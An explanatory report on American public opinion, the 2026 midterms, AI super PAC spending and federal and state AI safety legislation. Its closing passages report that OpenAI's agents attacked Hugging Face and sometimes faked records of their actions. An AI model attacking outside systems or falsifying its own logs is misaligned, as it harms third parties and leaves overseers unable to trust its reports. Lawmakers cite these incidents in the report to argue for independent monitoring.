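Some researchers who study AI's present-day harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, have objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of immediate harm, or as a benefit.

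The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. This is good evidence that individuals can take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because extinction could still take up legislators' time and newspaper space that would otherwise go to discrimination.

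*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much stronger message and a much less typical audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

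Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one.

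| How much people had heard of the argument before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who chose to attend a March talk on why AI might kill everyone don't represent the country, or even Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their average estimate of the risk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question, though only the audience was asked to assume that companies would be left alone.

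Self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people, but it can't by itself make the same person's answer change. Other features of the study could have produced the change. There was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average change would be overstated. Soares was also one of the two researchers.

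The pattern by familiarity is the most interesting result, but it needs careful interpretation because Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard of the argument only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little about the subject, which would create some of the pattern by itself. A message plausibly moves newcomers most, since they have the most to learn, but asking about familiarity before the talk would have been a better test. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, and the group is too small to support conclusions about experts.

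If the effect is real, it also helps explain why national polls moved so little. An hour of live argument and questions raised the average estimate by six points among people who had come to listen, so a headline about a resignation should have a much smaller effect.

### Polls from advocates

Groups that want stricter rules paid for many of the polls with the most striking results, but independent pollsters have found the same thing on several points.

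| Point | Advocate's poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concern and excitement | 56% concerned, 18% excited (AI Policy Institute) | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited (Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026)) |
| Binding safety standards | 78% for, 8% for no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 86% for, 9% against (Quinnipiac University) |
| Testing before release | 71% for, 13% against (AI Policy Institute) | 72% want tests by independent experts (Vigers and Lall) |
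| A pause until systems are safe | Just under two-thirds support it (Bryson Gillette) | 30% choose it from four options (Quinnipiac University) |

Of the two figures on standards, the independent one is higher. The Gallup result on testing is also persuasive, because its sponsor exists to keep the US competitive in technology and might have preferred to find that the public wanted AI developed quickly.

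Support for a pause is the exception, and the format of the questions explains most of it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least a third must have supported both, even though development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Among people who knew least about AI, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of this group supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever they read. The survey is fairly good evidence that a pause doesn't shock people, but it doesn't show that most of them would choose one.

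People's tendency to agree with statements also inflates some of the AI Policy Institute's figures. In its polling of likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed with a single statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. When the institute asked the same people whether they supported or opposed individual proposals, support was between 59% and 71%. Those proposals were different and more specific, so wording can't explain the whole gap, but the lower figures are a better guide to public support for a real bill.

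The institute deserves some credit for asking about federal oversight in eight ways and publishing the full range of results, 59% to 78%, when a less careful advocate might have published only the 78%. That figure came from a question that paired standards with a weak alternative. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and the loss of human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal uses of AI on the user. The 59% was for testing by the federal government for national security, which fits Gallup's finding that people would rather leave tests to independent experts.

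Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) includes a leading question. The progressive advocacy group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave examples that included nuclear weapons and blackmail. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The next published question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If people answered the questions in that order, the list of dangers may well have raised support for this requirement.

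Sampling is a separate problem from wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares surveys of opinion on AI but leaves out every opt-in poll. To show why, it cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Some of the opt-in respondents had presumably clicked through without reading.

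The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, and its results for young people look odd. Only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. Two weeks later, Pew found a gap of four points between adults under 30 and those 65 and over. Neither the slightly different age groups nor the institute's focus on likely voters rather than all adults seems enough to explain the discrepancy. Careless answers from young volunteers are a plausible cause, even though the institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks.

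If so, the error made the public look less worried than it is, the opposite of what the sponsor would have wanted. Cheap sampling can distort an advocate's poll as easily as loaded wording, and the two can bias the results in different directions. The institute's claim that worry about AI rises steeply with age should carry little weight against the surveys by Pew and Gallup. Its finding that voters prefer binding standards to both a ban and no rules is consistent with polls by Quinnipiac and CBS News, which used different questions and samples.

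## Whether concern about AI changes votes

Most Americans want AI developed more slowly and under binding rules, but few seem to have voted on that basis in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some of their victories to anger over AI data centres. The elections left little doubt that voters dislike data centres, but it is much less certain that this dislike, or worry about AI safety, moved many votes between the parties.

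A widely held view can still change few votes if its salience, or weight against other issues, is low. Suppose that 800 of a district's 1,000 voters want stricter AI rules, and one of two candidates for Congress promises them. Only 16 of the 800 care enough to switch from her opponent to her, and ten of the 200 who don't want the rules care enough to switch the other way. She gains six voters overall and her opponent loses six, so her lead grows by 12 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. Even with 80% support, the promise would decide only a very close race, and it would make no difference if her opponent promised the same.

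### What voters said mattered

Few people name AI when pollsters ask for the single most important issue. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Fewer than 4% named AI, while 29% named an economic issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes, and AI came last with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

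In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% named AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, compared with 93% who named inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)).

Exit polls, which interview people who have just voted or voted early, seem to contradict all this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This fits press reports of CNN's figures, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor and 33% a "major" one, or 56% in total. The final figures may differ slightly because exit pollsters adjust their results as officials count the votes.

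The exit polls produced a much higher number because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption one, and about as many the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). Voters could also call more than one issue crucial. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 62% called corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living. At least 21% therefore called both crucial. Saying that data centres were a factor also doesn't mean that they changed a vote, since a lifelong Democrat could call them crucial and vote as she always has.

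The exit polls also asked voters for one top issue, but AI wasn't on the list. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (Adevărul, 2026), a Romanian newspaper report on the NBC exit poll, gives the six options: the economy (39%), the state of democracy (33%), immigration (14%), healthcare (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). CNN's list was the same. NBC conducted its poll with other news organisations, so the networks probably used many of the same interviews, and their agreement about data centres isn't independent confirmation.

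Christian Britschgi argues in the Reason article that the low single-issue figures understate the importance of data centres. Practically nobody would have named them in 2024, so 3% is a large increase. Voters also worry mainly that data centres raise electricity prices, which many people would count as a cost-of-living issue. If he is right, though, those votes were about electricity bills.

The main difficulty in using the exit polls to judge the importance of AI safety is that they asked about "AI data centers". Someone whose electricity bill has risen and someone who fears losing control of AI could both call these a major factor. A voter who fears extinction from AI but doesn't object to a nearby data centre might say they weren't a factor at all. To separate these concerns, researchers could show voters pairs of invented candidates whose positions on data centres, safety testing and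 living costs vary at random, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with proposals for AI rules.

### Opposition to data centres

Opposition to nearby data centres grew quickly in the first half of 2026, reaching 61% of adults in the Annenberg survey by the summer. In the winter wave, 30% had been neutral, so opposition could have grown substantially without any supporter changing sides. It may have levelled off since then. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports its writers' own August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% were opposed. In an October CNBC poll, 63% didn't want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one (Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)).

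The August survey asked people to explain their views in their own words. The most common reason was the environment (28% of answers), followed by quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%), and utility bills (10%). These add up to 66%, close to the 65% who were opposed, which suggests that the researchers counted one main reason per opponent. If so, about a fifth of opponents objected mainly because they distrusted AI and its industry. The rest might have objected just as strongly to a factory that made as much noise and used as much water.

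People's views of data centres and of AI are still related. In the exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Dislike of AI could lead people to oppose data centres, but dislike of a local data centre could also turn people against AI. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. Some were not persuaded by hearing that data centres run services like Netflix, because those services already seemed to work well enough.

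Support for developing AI does not always extend to having a data centre nearby. In the CNBC poll, about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose it.

Voters decided 41 local ballot contests on data centres on election day, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. An article in Reason the day after the election counted two exceptions.

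Low salience matters much less in a ballot measure than in a race between candidates. A measure covers one subject, so a person who mildly dislikes data centres can vote against them without giving up anything she cares about more. In a race for Congress, she would have to weigh that dislike against taxes, abortion and her opinion of the president. The near-unanimous result overstates national opposition, though, because such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where a project has already caused a fight.

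### Party differences

In 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, by a similar margin on several quite different questions. The table includes the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which reports the winter wave of its survey.

| Question | Interviews in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
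| Oppose a data centre in their community (Talking Points Memo) | August | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times) | September | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

The four survey questions are too different to show whether party divisions over AI grew or shrank during the year. The Annenberg researchers stressed how little AI divided the parties in early 2026, while AP-NORC and YouGov found clear party gaps in the autumn. But the gap in Annenberg's own survey was already as wide as the later ones.

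The Annenberg researchers meant that AI was less divisive than *other issues*. They asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Among all adults, 24% said Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, a higher share than for any other area. Since most people have strong feelings about both politicians, even the 65-point gap probably reflects opinions of Trump and Harris more than opinions of AI.

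Pew Research Center asked the same two questions about confidence in 2024 and in February 2026, so the results can show whether the parties are moving apart. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the results by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
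| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% |

The parties swapped positions on government regulation between 2024 and 2026, probably because a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The gap between them stayed about the same size (16 points in 2024 and 13 in 2026), so this isn't evidence that they have polarised over AI.

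The change in views of companies is better evidence. The overall figure stayed at 59%, but the parties, which had been almost identical two years earlier, were now 12 points apart. AI companies didn't change ownership in 2025, so the new president can't be the direct cause. He may be an indirect one, since technology billionaires have spent a great deal on winning his favour, and Democrats could distrust AI companies because of that association.

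There is fairly good evidence that Democrats and Republicans are diverging over whether to trust AI companies. There is also some evidence that they are diverging over AI's effect on the environment, since Democrats accounted for much of the past year's rise in concern in AP-NORC's polling. It is unknown whether they are also diverging over the pace of AI or its dangers. In early 2026, most Republicans still wanted more done to regulate AI.

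### How voters rate parties and officials

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 30–October 5, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or had not taken them seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

AP-NORC found in September that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Their disapproval may have little to do with AI, since 63% of voters in the NBC exit poll disapproved of his presidency as a whole. The four-point difference could come from comparing adults with voters.

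Democrats have gained little from Trump's poor rating on AI. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, doubted that Democrats would do a better job than Trump.

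These answers help explain why AI seems to have changed so few votes. A voter who is very worried about AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has no reason to choose a party because of it.

Democrats may have a clearer advantage on data centres. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, said Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas in a Hart Research exit poll (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The group has an interest in persuading Democrats that opposing data centres wins elections. The result doesn't contradict AP-NORC's, because someone could trust Democrats to block a local data centre but trust neither party to keep AI under control.

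### Whether data centres helped the Democrats

CBS News concluded that opposition to data centres helped Democratic candidates, because most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. But most Republicans in its exit poll also opposed having a data centre in their area, and these Republicans still voted mainly for their own party, so for most of them the issue wasn't a reason to switch.

The researchers behind the August survey tried to measure the effect more carefully. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Party loyalty alone would produce much of that difference. In a sample with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who all voted for their own party, the Democratic share of the opponents' votes would be

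76 / (76 + 52) ≈ 0.59

or 59%, without data centres changing a single vote. The actual share, leaving out people who chose neither party, was about 66%. The researchers found that opposition to data centres still went with voting Democratic after they had accounted for people's party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

This is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it comes from one survey at one time. Two people who call themselves independents may differ in how much they dislike Trump, who spoke in favour of data centres, and this dislike could affect both their vote and their view of data centres. People also adopt the positions of candidates they already like.

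However, Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to attack. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to raise the subject. In either case, the comparison can't show that the advertisements lost votes.

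### AI money and single races

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI rules. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, both venture capitalists, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which shares its name with the London polling firm, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

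NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own account, more than $63 million. Stan gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. That excludes, for example, the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

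At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its record doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Her count combines the two industries, and one cryptocurrency super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, more than both AI networks together.

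Winning candidates didn't always share their backers' views either. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida with Leading the Future's help, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules could reasonably have chosen either man.

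In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The nickname may not explain her win, because Democrats also won Senate races in Georgia, Mississippi and Texas, and exit polls found voters unhappy with the economy, the war with Iran and Trump. In the NBC exit poll, 44% of voters said that opposing Trump was one reason for their choice in the House elections.

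PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the races for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control. It's also unclear how much their stance on data centres helped them, because Democrats were gaining almost everywhere that year and a single result can't show how the same candidate would have done without mentioning data centres.

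Comparing many races would give stronger evidence. Researchers could take districts with similar past results, candidates and spending, and check whether Democrats gained more where they campaigned against data centres. They would also need to account for local projects, since a candidate is most likely to attack data centres where residents are already angry about one.

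## How policymakers have received the safety debate

Many American officials share the public's worries about AI and want rules for it. But by early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and President Trump was relying on a voluntary agreement with AI companies. California, New York and Illinois, however, had passed safety laws for frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

### Surveys of officials

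The most informative survey of American officials is several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 524 elected officials of counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and threats to US democracy (53%) between 2025 and 2050. Forty-eight percent expected fewer jobs in their own communities, and 17% expected more. None of these risks involves AI escaping human control, which was a less familiar idea then.

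| Officials who thought the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

The overall rise is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for the change is only about six points. The share of officials expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Pew's measure of public concern had its one large increase at about the same time, so officials probably reacted to ChatGPT much as their voters did.

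The Republican shift halved the gap between the parties, from 32 points to 16. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms, so their remaining disagreement was more about policies than dangers. Overall, 72% of officials supported rules to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

An even older survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found a similar pattern among state legislators. It was emailed to 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 answered. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom wanted looser oversight. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so small differences between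 the parties could be chance, but the gap over formal regulation is too large for that. The 2% who replied may also have been unusually interested in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills through state legislatures, showing how agreement about AI can break down. In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who let AI alone decide whom to interview in person should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans voted against the proposal, even though it included no penalties.

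The researchers call such early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule to prevent a heavier one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards one. If that is right, the high support for regulation in both surveys is weak evidence of which laws officials would vote for.

Newer surveys of legislators and their staff are harder to trust. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of aides wanted federal and state governments to share responsibility for regulating AI, with almost no difference between the parties, but it doesn't give the number of respondents. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* found that 77% of Republican aides and 96% of Democratic aides preferred government to private industry as the regulator. In Ohio, 40 state legislators replied to a March 2026 poll,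 and 38% were undecided about whether the state government should use more AI, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

One recent survey was large but concerned officials' own use of AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

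The broadest recent evidence on Congress comes from the news site NOTUS, which in June 2026 sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical, while fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. The reporter admitted that her method was subjective, and she found enough material to classify slightly less than half of Congress.

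A member of Congress can be positive about AI and still favour safety rules. For example, NOTUS was likely to count a senator as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure, but that senator might also want the government to test AI models. The count is therefore better evidence that the parties disagree about AI in general than that they disagree about AI safety.

### Preemption, from 2025 to the midterms

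In 2024, a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. In 2025, the argument in Congress turned to preemption, the use of a federal law or order to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. House Republicans proposed to block most state and local AI regulation for ten years. On July 1, 2025, the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

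In November 2025, Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). That attempt also failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

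The order had little effect at first. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May 2026 that the Justice Department had set up its task force but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled.

The White House was open to some oversight. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the administration considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to how the government approves drugs. In June, Trump signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies, according to NOTUS.

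The most detailed safety proposal came from the House. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It applied to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a frontier model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main requirements:

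- Companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.
- Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether companies were following their plans.
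- Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.
- States couldn't regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

The draft was later split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a committee had approved several of them by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing.

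The summer's incidents increased the pressure to act. On September 15, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte and Trahan, sent a letter asking House leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur" (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. But the day before the letter, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The House soon left for a recess that lasted through the elections, departing a day early after Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled votes (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

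Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit (*‘Robust Internal Control’*, September 2026). The accord and the House draft both include outside auditors, and the main difference is that a company could ignore its auditor under the accord without paying a fine.

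### Congress since the midterms

On November 19, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus can't pass bills itself, but it plans to promote safety bills and to gather experts quickly when an AI system causes an incident. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) calls it the first in Congress with this focus. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) reports that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, a notable number when the White House opposes regulation.

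The same day, Trahan announced a change to the FRONTIER Act that may matter more. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Her new version sets a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would apply under the new version but not under the original. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the change by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

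Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January. They could pass Trahan's bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats to override a veto. A binding law before 2029 therefore probably depends on Trump's consent or on many more Republicans breaking with him than the caucus suggests.

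Democrats also disagree about how to organise the work. Some want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers, according to Lau and colleagues. The leaders of both parties in the House backed limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and hoped to add these limits to the defence bill. Members who worry about AI support chip controls, as do members who mainly worry about China.

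### What the states have done

California's SB 53 of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require independent tests or state approval before a company releases a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI models. Lawyers at DLA Piper think the Obernolte–Trahan draft borrowed from all three laws (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

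Most state AI laws deal with matters outside the safety debate, such as how state agencies use AI and how to protect children. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts more than 1,000 state bills in 2025 and about 100 new laws in 38 states. An industry group counted 131 laws, presumably because it used a broader definition.

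These totals exaggerate how much states have regulated. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) used a language model, with human checks, to classify state AI bills. It found that 61.7% would regulate AI, but one in four would only create a task force, study or report. A legislator can sponsor such a bill to show concern about AI without deciding anything about it.

Some Republicans, as well as Democrats, support state safety laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew his bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

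### Why some officials resist safety rules

Many Republicans in Congress say the US must stay ahead of China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that Americans could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. But she was speaking in support of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which includes audits and fines, so she was objecting more to the number of rulebooks than to regulation itself. Competition with China is also a stronger argument against a long pause, which could end the US lead, than against publishing a safety plan, which probably wouldn't.

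Other policymakers stress growth. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that AI could bring "a quantum leap in the quality of life", and that less government involvement would be better. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, a figure based on the industry's own assumption that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws. The group's complaint about inconsistent state laws is easier to accept, since a small company may struggle to follow 50 definitions of an AI product.

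Speaker Johnson argued differently on CNN in September, saying that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people developing the technology and should work in partnership with the industry (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). He has a point about expertise. Congress abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and lobbyists and companies now fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. But this lack of expertise is an equally good reason for Congress to hire its own experts, because the companies have a stake in the rules.

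Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" and argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The companies' own disclosures make it hard to dismiss the summer's break-ins as a hoax, though they don't show that AI is likely to cause extinction. He is partly right about existing law, since hacking is already a crime. But criminal law usually applies after the damage is done, and OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

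### Why others support them

The ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September cited that incident as a warning shot. They said Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting", in which the public learns only what companies choose to disclose. They also pointed to evidence that OpenAI's agents had sometimes faked records of their actions. Independent monitoring would address this problem directly, however likely or unlikely a larger disaster is.

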